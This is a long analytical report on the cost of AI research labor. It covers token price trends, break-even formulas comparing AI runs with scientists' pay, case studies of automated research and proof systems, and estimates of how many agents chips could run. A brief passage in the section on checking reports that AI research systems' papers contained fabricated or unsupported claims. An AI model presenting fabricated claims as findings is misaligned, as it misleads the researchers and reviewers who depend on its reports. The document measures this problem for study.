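They also follow the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index gives equal weight to all listed models, including expensive ones that few people may use. This seems to explain only part of the gap. When Zhu followed the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price per token still fell by only 0.46 log points a year for a middling level and 0.84 (a 2.3-fold fall) for a higher one.

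The periods also differ. Emberson and Roodman's data go back to 2023, while the seven months without a decline make up more than a third of Zhu's period. The index also includes many older capability levels, whose prices fall more slowly.

Finally, the two methods value improvement differently. In the main version of Zhu's index, a model that is one standard deviation more capable typically sells for about 1.75 times as much. If such a model appears at the old price, the index counts it as a 1.75-fold price cut. Emberson and Roodman instead look for the cheapest model that matches the old one. If that model costs a tenth as much, they record a tenfold fall, even if most of the market is still at the old price.

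Nobody yet knows how much each difference matters. Zhu's token counts cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest way to reach a given score, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

Other records of token prices are closer to Zhu's result. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, a fall of 1.6- to 1.9-fold a year. Fortune (2026) reports that token prices have fallen more than 90% since 2023, or at least about twofold a year.

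The price buyers pay can also change when list prices don't. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 in September, based on data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. This may be partly because businesses moved to cheaper models, since the leading models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September.

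The 13-fold fall is the better guide for a laboratory that repeats well-defined tasks and always switches to the cheapest adequate model. A laboratory that stays with one model would see almost no fall in price. Zhu's index describes the whole market and does not measure the cost of finishing a piece of research.

### Chips, software and profit margins

AI work can become cheaper because chips improve, because software needs less computation, or because companies accept lower profits. Chip improvement is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI calculated chip price-performance by dividing the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Since 2023, price-performance has grown 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

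The estimate uses each chip's theoretical maximum speed, so it may understate progress for inference, since the capacity to run agents has recently grown faster than computing power. It also reflects chip makers' profits. Google's TPU v6e gives about two and a half times the computing power per dollar of the average purchase in late 2025, partly because Google pays close to the cost of production for its own chips, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin.

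If the cost of AI work falls 13-fold in a year and chips account for a 1.49-fold fall, other factors account for the remaining 8.7-fold. On a log scale, chips explain only about 16% of the total fall.

To separate the effects of software and profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The researchers took the price decline for open-weight models, removed the part due to better chips, and attributed the rest to software. Comparing this with the decline for all models gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking margins.

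| Yearly fall in cost at fixed performance | GPQA Diamond | AIME (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Part due to chips | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Part due to software | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Remainder, including lower margins | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |

The three parts multiply to give the total. The 90% interval for the software part is about 1.5-fold to 7-fold. The result depends on using only models that had a better score or a lower price than earlier ones. Companies may also sell below cost. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, suggested that prices would fall much more slowly if they included AI companies' losses.

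"Software" here covers several kinds of improvement. Epoch AI lists better training, which lets smaller models match larger ones, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers. Models can also learn to reason more briefly, and providers can use less memory for each session.

Only the part of the price decline that comes from software adds to the growth in computing power. If inference compute grows 3.3-fold a year and software cuts the computation per task to a third, AI labor on the same set of tasks grows about tenfold. Multiplying 3.3 by the full 13-fold price decline would count better chips twice and count lower profits as extra work.

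### How fast algorithms improve

Most estimates of progress in algorithms concern training compute. A widely used estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls about threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at four- to eightfold, using two families of Meta's Llama models, but one of its intervals includes no gain.

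A later analysis got much higher figures. Its author tracked the least training compute used to reach each level of capability between 2023 and 2025, and calculated how fast it fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. A critic replied that the method was unreliable because the rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. Newer models may also be tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models save training compute partly by using more inference compute. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low, and forecast about 13-fold over the next year for one level of capability.

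Part of the dispute comes from using one name for two quantities. The later analysis measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. They can do this by copying known methods or distilling a stronger model, but neither helps as much with reaching a capability that no model has yet. Catch-up is the relevant rate for the price of work that models could already do last year, but it probably overstates how much algorithms speed up progress at the frontier.

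Estimates of the gain from better algorithms also depend on the amount of training compute. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), one earlier study put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold, but the gain could be only 20-fold for small training runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the gain from hardware. Most of the difference comes from the Chinchilla rule and the switch from LSTMs, an older design for language models, to transformers, both of which help more in larger training runs. Some of the measured progress may therefore depend on training compute continuing to grow.

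Savings in training compute reduce the cost of running a model by a smaller factor. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model's size grows with the square root of its training compute. If developers need only a third as much training compute for the same capability, the model is about 1.7 times smaller and uses about 1.7 times less compute per token. A 60-fold saving in training compute reduces compute per token only about eightfold. The estimate from open-weight prices, a threefold decline per year, is therefore a better guide to the cost of AI labor than savings in training compute, despite its wide interval.

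### Last year's work and this year's hardest work

A price at fixed capability exists only for work that some model can already do, because the spending needed to reach a given score is finite only if the model can reach that score (METR, 2026). The cost of work at the edge of what AI can do has been rising. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best model on a benchmark grew 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer.

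AI's progress depends on this extra spending more in some tasks than in others. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when the researchers held cost constant. The effect was much smaller in mathematics, where a model that cost $0.10 to test could match one from about three months earlier that cost $1 to test.

Suppose a laboratory spends $100,000 a year on routine tasks at $10 each and another $100,000 on tasks that only the best model can do, at $1,000 each. A year later, the price of the routine tasks has fallen 13-fold, but the hardest tasks that models can now do still cost $1,000 each.

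| Work bought for $100,000 | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| First year's routine tasks | 10,000 | 130,000 |
| Hardest tasks AI can do that year | 100 | 100 |

If the cost of the hardest tasks had tripled, the low end of the measured range, the laboratory could afford only 33 of them.

The value of the extra routine work depends on how well it replaces harder work. If both kinds have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 13 times as much routine work raises research output only 1.9-fold. Moving some of the money spent on routine work to harder work raises the gain to about 2.5-fold. Even if routine work were free, output could rise at most fourfold, the same limit as in the task models when AI can do half of the tasks.

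However, this year's hardest work soon becomes cheaper too. Epoch AI gives the example of a software project that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it. If the price falls tenfold a year, the project costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the faster rate that Roodman and Bye report for newly reached levels of performance, waiting six months would cut the cost by almost 90%. A laboratory that can wait may therefore get far more work from the same budget, but one that needs the result for its next experiment has to pay the higher price.

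## Cost studies: AI research labor against scientists' salaries

A laboratory with a fixed budget can spend it on AI or on people. AI is the cheaper way to get a result when:

(k + v) / p < w × h

Here k is the cost of one AI run, v is the cost of checking it, p is the chance that it succeeds, w is the full hourly cost of a scientist, and h is the hours of a scientist's work that a successful run saves. Dividing by p accounts for failed runs, which someone also has to check.

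Suppose a scientist costs $80 an hour and needs eight hours for a task, so doing it by hand costs $640. An AI run costs $30, plus $80 for the hour the scientist spends checking it. If half of the runs succeed, each successful result costs an average of $220. If only one in ten succeeds, the average is $1,100, and the scientist is cheaper. The two costs are equal when about 17% of runs succeed.

The laboratory could instead let AI try once and have the scientist do the task if the run fails. At p = 0.5, the average cost is then $110 plus half of $640, or $430. This saves less money than retrying until a run succeeds, but the break-even point is still 17%, because in both cases an attempt has to cost less than it saves on average (p × w × h).

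The formula assumes that the scientist always succeeds and that nobody checks their work. These assumptions make little difference for routine tasks but can matter a great deal for an open problem in mathematics, because most people who try to solve one also fail.

### What an hour of a scientist's time costs

*Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Stipends* (2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), sets the yearly stipend for postdocs on NIH fellowships at $63,480 for a new postdoc and $77,076 for one with at least seven years of experience. Most host institutions also get $12,400 per fellow for costs such as health insurance. Together, the stipend and this allowance come to between $38 and $45 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year. Postdocs without these fellowships can expect similar pay at universities such as Vanderbilt, whose *Minimum Salary and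 Stipend Levels* sets the NIH scale as the minimum for all full-time postdocs. A PhD student on an NIH fellowship costs at most about $25 an hour, including the NIH's contribution to tuition.

These figures leave out most of the cost of laboratory space and administration. The example's $80 an hour is $160,000 a year, which could be the cost of a postdoc with high overhead or of a more senior scientist. People with skills that companies want cost more. Epoch AI assumes that an hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100, and the figure in METR's cost data is about $120.

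A higher hourly cost makes AI more attractive, but it also makes checking more expensive if the same person does it. If checking takes c hours, v is w × c, and the condition becomes:

k < w × (p × h − c)

Suppose one run in five succeeds and the other figures stay the same. On average, a run then saves 1.6 hours of work and takes one hour to check, for a net saving of 0.6 hours. A $30 run saves money if the scientist costs more than $50 an hour, so an industrial laboratory might automate the task while a university leaves it to a postdoc.

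### The hourly cost of AI agents

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) estimates the cost of using AI agents to do an hour's worth of human work. Ord took a METR chart of how each model's 50% time horizon grows with spending per task, and divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost.

Each model has what Ord calls a sweet spot, the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest. Hourly cost at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Beyond the sweet spot, spending rises faster than task length. Grok 4's hourly cost rose to $13 near its limit, and o3's to $350.

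Half of the runs at a model's 50% horizon fail, so Ord's figures imply these costs before any checking:

| Model and task length | Hourly cost | Cost per run | Cost per success | Engineer at $120 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $20 | $90 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $480 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $1,050 | $180 |

Ord warns that the OpenAI figures may be several times too high, because METR estimated them from the price of o1, an older and expensive model. If the true costs were a quarter as high, GPT-5 would be cheaper than the engineer on two-hour tasks, but o3 would still be more expensive at its limit. He concludes there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising as horizons grow, and that practical use of agents will therefore lag behind METR's trend.

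A later analysis of METR's data disputes this, arguing that Ord divided the wrong cost by the horizon. METR's chart shows a spending cap for each task, which has to be high enough to allow a few expensive successes on very long tasks that raise the measured horizon. Most runs cost much less than the cap. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. By this analysis, Ord's method overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64.

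The same author found that recent models' successful runs on tasks near their 50% horizon cost about 3% as much as paying a person to do the same work, and that this percentage had not risen as horizons grew. When spending was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and models may succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap for them. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3, but not those of most other models.

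The later analysis better reflects what an ordinary run costs, while Ord's figures are closer to the cost of pushing a model to its limit. Even those high costs may fall quickly for a given task. At the 13-fold annual price decline in Epoch AI's benchmark study, the price of o3's work would fall from $350 an hour to $27 after one year.

In measurements from the summer of 2026, the cost of a run varied widely between models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on AI research and development tasks. The mean cost per task ranged from $3.90 for LongCat-2.0 to $89.90 for Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest score (0.790). GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50 per task, so Claude Opus 4.7 cost more than five times as much for a slightly higher score. That improvement is worth paying for only if failures or checking are expensive. In the example at the start of this section, raising the cost of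 a run from $16.50 to $89.90 would be worthwhile only if it raised the success rate from 50% to at least 88%.

### Papers written by AI

The company Sakana AI built the AI Scientist, one of the first systems to carry out a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions. The first starts from code that people provide and costs about $10 to $15 per paper. The second writes its own code and uses more computation to search through possible experiments.

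The team submitted three papers from the second version to a conference workshop, where reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. The workshop accepts 70% of submissions, and one of the three papers scored above the average acceptance threshold. The team judged that none of them was good enough for the main conference. People had picked the most promising outputs at each stage, so each submitted paper cost more than a single run.

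Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided this selection in *FARS* by releasing everything their system produced. FARS wrote 166 papers on AI in 417 hours for about $186,000, or $1,120 per paper, including the chips for its experiments. Volunteer researchers recruited by Analemma, the company behind FARS, reviewed 140 of the papers on the scale of a leading machine learning conference, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance.

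Sixteen papers, or 11%, had an average score of 6, and no reviewer gave any paper more than that. At that rate, an acceptable paper costs about $9,800. But 14 of the 16 had only one reviewer. A paper with more than one reviewer could average 6 only if every reviewer gave it a 6, and just 2 of the 95 such papers averaged 6. At the rate for those 95 papers, an acceptable paper costs about $53,000, as much as employing an NIH-funded postdoc for seven or eight months. A postdoc could plausibly write such a paper in that time, so by this measure FARS is not clearly cheaper.

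Other systems also have high failure rates. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), DeepScientist generated about 5,000 ideas, tested 1,100 and made 21 findings that counted as progress. It used more than 20,000 GPU-hours, or around 950 per finding. Improving an existing paper is a smaller job. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises a paper through five rounds of AI review and new experiments for about $65.

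### Kosmos and the six-month estimate

Kosmos, an AI system from the research organization FutureHouse and its spinout Edison Scientific, analyzes a dataset that a scientist provides. In one run it reads about 1,500 papers and does about 166 data analyses. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) announced in *Kosmos* a price of $200 a run, which they call heavily discounted. Seven scientists who had tried it estimated that the findings from one run would have taken them about six months on average to produce.

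In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three of the system's reports. The experts confirmed 79% of the statements overall. They confirmed 86% of those based on data analysis but only 58% of those that combined evidence into an interpretation. Rodriques and Hinks add that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, so they often run it several times on the same question.

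Six months of a postdoc's time costs about $43,000 at $40 an hour. If only one run in 20 produces a finding worth that much, and a postdoc needs a 40-hour week to check each run, a useful finding costs $36,000, which is still less than $43,000. Checking accounts for 89% of that cost, so doubling the price of a run would raise the total by only about 11%.

The six-month estimate is the weak point because the scientists made it after seeing the results, when it is hard to judge how long a discovery would have taken. Counting 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis gives 4.1 months, but a person working on the same question would probably skip most of the papers. Better evidence comes from three findings that Kosmos reproduced, which had taken scientists about four months each, but Rodriques and Hinks don't know how much of that time the scientists spent on the finding. Kosmos also didn't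 collect the data, which in one case came from experiments on mice.

Google's AI co-scientist proposes hypotheses but does not perform or analyze experiments, according to Mitchener and colleagues. We know of no published figure for its cost per hypothesis. Such a figure would not be comparable with the cost of a paper, because a laboratory still has to test each hypothesis.

### Proofs with a disclosed bill

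Mathematics has the best cost records, partly because proofs written in Lean are easy to check. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other models solved none.

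Its 66 failures used up their budgets, so the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also reports further attempts, often with larger budgets. In total, GPT-6 Astra solved five problems for more than $220,000, or $44,000 per problem. It solved two of them in all ten attempts, but it made 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems without solving any. The chance of success therefore varied far more between problems than between attempts, and a laboratory would do better to try each problem once or twice than to keep retrying the ones it fails to solve.

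*OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 easier conjectures about number sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The models resolved 22% to 30% of them, and successful attempts cost $6 to $10 on average. If every failed attempt used the full $50, the total cost per resolved conjecture would be between $130 and $190.

| Work | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success, with failures | Check |
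|---|---|---|---|
| OEIS Open | $6 to $10 on average | At most about $130 to $190 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | $218 and $247 | About $10,000 | Lean |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | $47 to $1,384 | About $44,000 | Lean |

Companies usually disclose only the cost of their successes. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens its model needed to solve ten long-standing problems at roughly $2,000. The wording suggests a total for all ten, but Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, read the figure as the cost of each problem. He also noted that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems it had tried without success. After the problems were solved, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model translated the proofs into Lean.

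OpenAI's earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture took about 32 hours and $1,000, according to EPRI (2026), which describes human verification as the main bottleneck. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Levent Alpöge has not disclosed how much computation the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took.

The largest known cost is for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work took roughly 10,000 agents and cost "millions of dollars". Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's count of 130 billion output tokens for this problem and 300 billion for all the problems it tried. He calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices.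 The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million, though OpenAI used an unreleased model that may have cost more or less to run.

At $80 an hour, $6.5 million pays for about 41 working years. That would be expensive for an ordinary result, but mathematicians had already spent far more time on this problem without solving it. OpenAI got its proof in 88 hours, while Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working on related problems with help from AI, needed almost a year for their breakthrough. The crossover formula does not account for speed, so it undervalues AI when a laboratory is competing to finish first.

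### Why the crossover comes task by task

AI becomes cheaper than a scientist at different times for different tasks, because success rates and checking times vary by task. The next table illustrates this with invented figures for three tasks and a scientist who costs $80 an hour.

| Task | Hours by hand | Hours to check | Cost of a run | Chance of success | Cost with AI | Cost by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
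| Fix a program that has automatic tests | 4 | 0.25 | $5 | 80% | $31 | $320 |
| Review the literature on a topic | 40 | 10 | $20 | 60% | $1,367 | $3,200 |
| Interpret an unclear experiment | 8 | 6 | $30 | 50% | $1,020 | $640 |

Making AI runs free would not change which tasks are worth automating. Interpreting the experiment would still cost $960 with AI, because checking an interpretation takes nearly as long as making one. When k is zero, the condition reduces to p > c/h, which means the success rate has to exceed the ratio of checking time to working time, regardless of the scientist's pay.

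The same arithmetic explains why checking becomes the main cost as runs get cheaper. In the first example, a run costs $30 and checking costs $80, so checking is 73% of the total. If the price of a run falls 13-fold, that share rises to 97%, and the cost of a result falls only from $220 to about $165.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) found this pattern in an engineering study, where electricity was the smallest cost and labor the largest. To get comparable results, the researchers first had to write and calibrate a checking program for each new type of task and keep the runs isolated from each other. This work is a fixed cost. A checking program that takes 40 hours to write at $80 an hour adds $320 per task if a laboratory uses it for ten tasks, but only $3.20 if it uses it for a thousand. Repetitive work therefore reaches the crossover earlier than unusual work.

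A low success rate raises the cost of human checking per correct solution. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a project in which Google DeepMind assessed 200 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found only 6.5% meaningfully correct. At that rate, an expert would have to read about 15 solutions to find one that was correct. If each took four hours, checking would cost about $4,900 per correct solution.

### Cheaper ways to check

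AI can also do the checking, but unreliably when quality is a matter of judgment. Yamada and colleagues' automated reviewer agreed with a conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. But it accepted about 52% of the recent papers the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for people. It also accepted about 83% of the good papers, so if only one paper in ten were good, about 85% of the papers it accepted would be bad.

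*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed et al., 2026) tested this approach on papers from six AI research systems. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the papers. Human experts then rated these ten mostly as rejections or borderline rejections, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations. Spending more did not solve the problem, because the cheapest system did better with the experts than the most expensive one, which read 38 times as many tokens.

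Formal proof is much more reliable. Without Lean, checking mathematics takes many people. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project, First Proof, that needed 30 referees to review 39 submissions and would need referees again for every new system. Lean can check any number of attempts automatically, but the AI must first write the proof in Lean, which raises the cost of the run. The proof about unit distances was 18 pages long in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines long in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

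Where people still have to check the results, their time limits how much AI labor a laboratory can use. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) includes this limit in its cost model, in which a team can pay for more agents than its developers can supervise. For a scientist who only checks results, the limit in researcher-equivalents is p × h/c, where p is the success rate, h is the hours a person would need to do the task, and c is the hours needed to check one run. With a 50% success rate, eight-hour tasks and one hour of checking per run, a scientist working 2,000 hours a year can check 2,000 runs and accept 1,000 results. Those results replace 8,000 hours of work, or four researcher-equivalents, regardless of how many chips the laboratory has.

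Longer tasks can raise this limit. If AI did 40-hour tasks just as reliably and checking still took an hour, one person could oversee 20 researcher-equivalents. If checking took five hours, the limit would stay at four.

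## Hardware counts: how many AI workers the chips could run

In 2025, OpenAI's chips could supply the labor of several million people on the tasks that AI can do. The chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run tens of millions of agents, or even billions. These estimates cover different chips and define a worker in different ways.

| Estimate | Chips covered | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Tokens per day ÷ tokens in a person's workday | 7 million workers (90% interval: 400,000 to 300 million) |
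| Epoch AI, 2025 | OpenAI's inference chips | Computing power ÷ computing power of a brain | About 100,000 workers |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | World production, 2025 to 2027 | Memory shipments, converted into chips and then into agents | 33 to 170 million agents using leading models |
| Li and Bye, 2026 | World production, 2025 to 2027 | The same, with an efficient open model | 1.9 billion agents |
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs*, 2024 | The chips that trained GPT-4 | Tokens per second ÷ 10 | 300,000 copies |
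| AI 2027, 2025 | 6% of the leading company's chips in late 2027 | Memory bandwidth | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed |

The agents and copies run nonstop, so each one works as many hours as 4.2 full-time employees.

### OpenAI's chips in 2025

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output from both hardware and usage. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, enough for roughly 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At GPT-5's estimated 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that compute could generate on the order of 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

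The usage estimate starts from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for other companies' software that calls OpenAI's models makes it 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so the figure for OpenAI is plausible.

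Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the 240,000 tokens of thinking a person does in a workday gives 80 million workers. Using GPT-5's token consumption on METR's tasks instead gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI's median of 7 million combines these two conversions.

Epoch AI's brain method divides the same 10²⁵ FLOP by the computation a brain does in a whole day, which gives about 100,000 workers. However, Epoch AI's other estimates assume an eight-hour workday. On that basis, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of the main estimate.

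Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even 400,000 digital workers would be a large addition to AI research. But in the usage estimate, four-fifths of OpenAI's tokens went to ChatGPT users and so were not available for research.

### Why memory sets the number of agents

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate starts from arithmetic speed, but memory often limits agents more. For each token an agent writes, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and the agent's cache (the stored results of processing earlier text) from memory.

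A chip can fetch the parameters once and use them for many agents, but each agent has its own cache. This creates two limits:

agents that fit in memory = (memory − size of parameters) ÷ cache per agent

agents at speed v = (bandwidth ÷ v − size of parameters) ÷ cache per agent

Bandwidth is the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, and v is the number of tokens each agent writes per second. The lower of the two limits applies.

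Suppose each chip has 0.3 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second, and the links between chips cause no delay. The model's parameters take up 1 terabyte, and each agent's cache takes up 5 gigabytes. These are invented round numbers.

| | 8 linked chips | 72 linked chips |
|---|---|---|
| Total memory | 2.4 terabytes | 21.6 terabytes |
| Agents at 20 tokens a second | 280 (35 per chip) | 4,120 (57 per chip) |
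| Agents at 50 tokens a second | 56 (7 per chip) | 2,104 (29 per chip) |

Memory capacity limits the number of agents at the lower speed, and bandwidth limits it at the higher speed. The larger group supports more agents per chip because all 72 chips share one copy of the parameters, which leaves more memory and bandwidth for the caches.

If the model has 50 billion active parameters, the 2,104 agents need about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip to generate their tokens, not counting attention over earlier text. That is only about 7% of an H100's peak, so arithmetic is not the constraint here.

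Chips that share a model must exchange results for every token, so a large group helps only if its links are fast. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites measurements of Nvidia's B200 chip running the model DeepSeek R1. Each chip produced 941 tokens a second in a standard eight-chip server and 4,130, or 4.4 times as many, in a rack that links 72 of the same chips.

Software can matter even more. Between February and May 2026, changes to an open-source program for running models raised the output of AMD's MI355X chip from 192 to 3,660 tokens a second on one model. The same chips can therefore run many more agents within a few months.

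### Measuring agents per megawatt

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many agents a system can run at once. The test replays recorded sessions in which agents fixed problems in real software. The sessions have up to 200 turns, and the input for each request averages about 27,000 tokens but can reach 131,000.

The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a speed target, then searches for the highest number that meets it. For the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the targets are 20, 60 and 180 tokens a second. At least three-quarters of requests must reach the target speed, and 95% must start producing output within 10, 5 or 3 seconds, depending on the target.

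Dividing the number of agents by the system's power use gives agents per megawatt, which matters where electricity is scarce. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives these results for two generations of Nvidia chips:

| | H200 | GB300, in a 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per chip | 1.4 | 57.5 |
| Agents per megawatt | 2,600 | 61,400 |

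Nvidia credits the improvement to the fast links among the rack's 72 chips. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because Nvidia itself tuned the software for the GB300, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and expects that the H200 could do better. The power figures cover only the processors and their memory. A data center also needs power for cooling, networks and other equipment, so it runs fewer agents per megawatt than these figures suggest.

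A slower speed target lets the same chips run more agents, but each agent does less work. An agent that writes 20 tokens a second without stopping produces 72,000 tokens an hour, less than the 100,000 to 1 million that GPT-5 needed for an hour of human work. At 180 tokens a second, it produces 648,000 an hour.

### Memory shipments through 2027

Li and Bye estimated how many agents the world's new chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips companies can make, so they started with projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027. They calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run.

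Agents using the most capable models would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running around the clock works 4.2 times as many hours as a full-time employee, so this equals about 33 to 170 million agents running at once. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Based on that chip count, each chip would run only about one to five agents with the leading models.

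Switching to the cheaper model therefore multiplies the number of agents by 11 to 58, but the extra agents help a laboratory only with tasks that the cheaper model can do.

Counting agents from HBM shipments overstates how many will be running by the end of 2027. Manufacturers still have to build the memory into chips and servers, and Li and Bye warn that data center construction could delay their use. Electricity is also an obstacle, since at 61,400 agents per megawatt, 1.9 billion agents would need 31 gigawatts for the processors and memory alone. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips in its sales data needed just over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder. However, the method leaves out agents that could run on chips without HBM, such as Groq's, which keep their memory on the processor.

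Customers may also not want this many agents at current prices. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the computing power served paying customers, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. But the leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices might therefore have to fall, which would help laboratories that buy AI labor. However, *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

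Counts of agents in use are much lower. TechNode's *China’s active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number in China at 4.95 million in 2026. Reaching 197 million by 2030 would require the number to grow 2.5-fold a year. An "active" agent may run for only part of the day, so these figures are not directly comparable with the number of agents that chips could run nonstop.

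### Growth in the capacity to run agents

Li combines chip sales with an index of inference performance to estimate that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power in 8-bit arithmetic (a low-precision format common in inference) grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

Memory data support the same conclusion. Epoch AI estimates the total memory bandwidth of AI chips sold by multiplying shipments by each chip's bandwidth. This total has grown 4.1-fold a year, which is closer to the growth in agent capacity than to the growth in computing power.

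In the model of idea production, progress would continue at about 35 times the past rate if research input grew 4.6-fold a year, compared with about 22 times if it grew 2.6-fold. Both estimates of progress assume that AI supplies nearly all research input and can do every task.

The faster rate may not last, because part of it probably comes from the move from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks. Once most chips are in large racks, that source of growth will be gone, and further gains will have to come from better memory, even larger groups of chips or better software.

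It would also be a mistake to multiply the 4.6-fold growth by the roughly threefold yearly saving that the price studies attribute to software. Those studies subtracted only a 1.4-fold improvement in chips, so part of that saving may come from better memory and links, which the 4.6-fold figure already includes.

### How earlier forecasts compare

Davidson predicted that by the time OpenAI had trained GPT-5, its training chips could run 3 million copies of the model, each at 10 tokens a second. Epoch AI estimated 19 trillion tokens a day for 2025, which is about 220 million a second, or 22 million copies at Davidson's rate.

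The forecast was too low because GPT-5 needed much less computation per token than Davidson expected. He assumed it would have ten times as many parameters as GPT-4 and use 10¹³ FLOP per token. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 5 × 10¹¹, one-twentieth as much. This difference more than offset the shortfall in OpenAI's inference chips, which supplied only about 40% of the computation he had assumed.

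*Counting AGIs* also covers a 2024 forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. He assumed that better software would keep the cost per token flat as models improved. His figure is close to the low end of Li and Bye's estimate of full-time equivalents, but he was describing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can. Today's agents can't do that, so a similar number of them represents much less labor.

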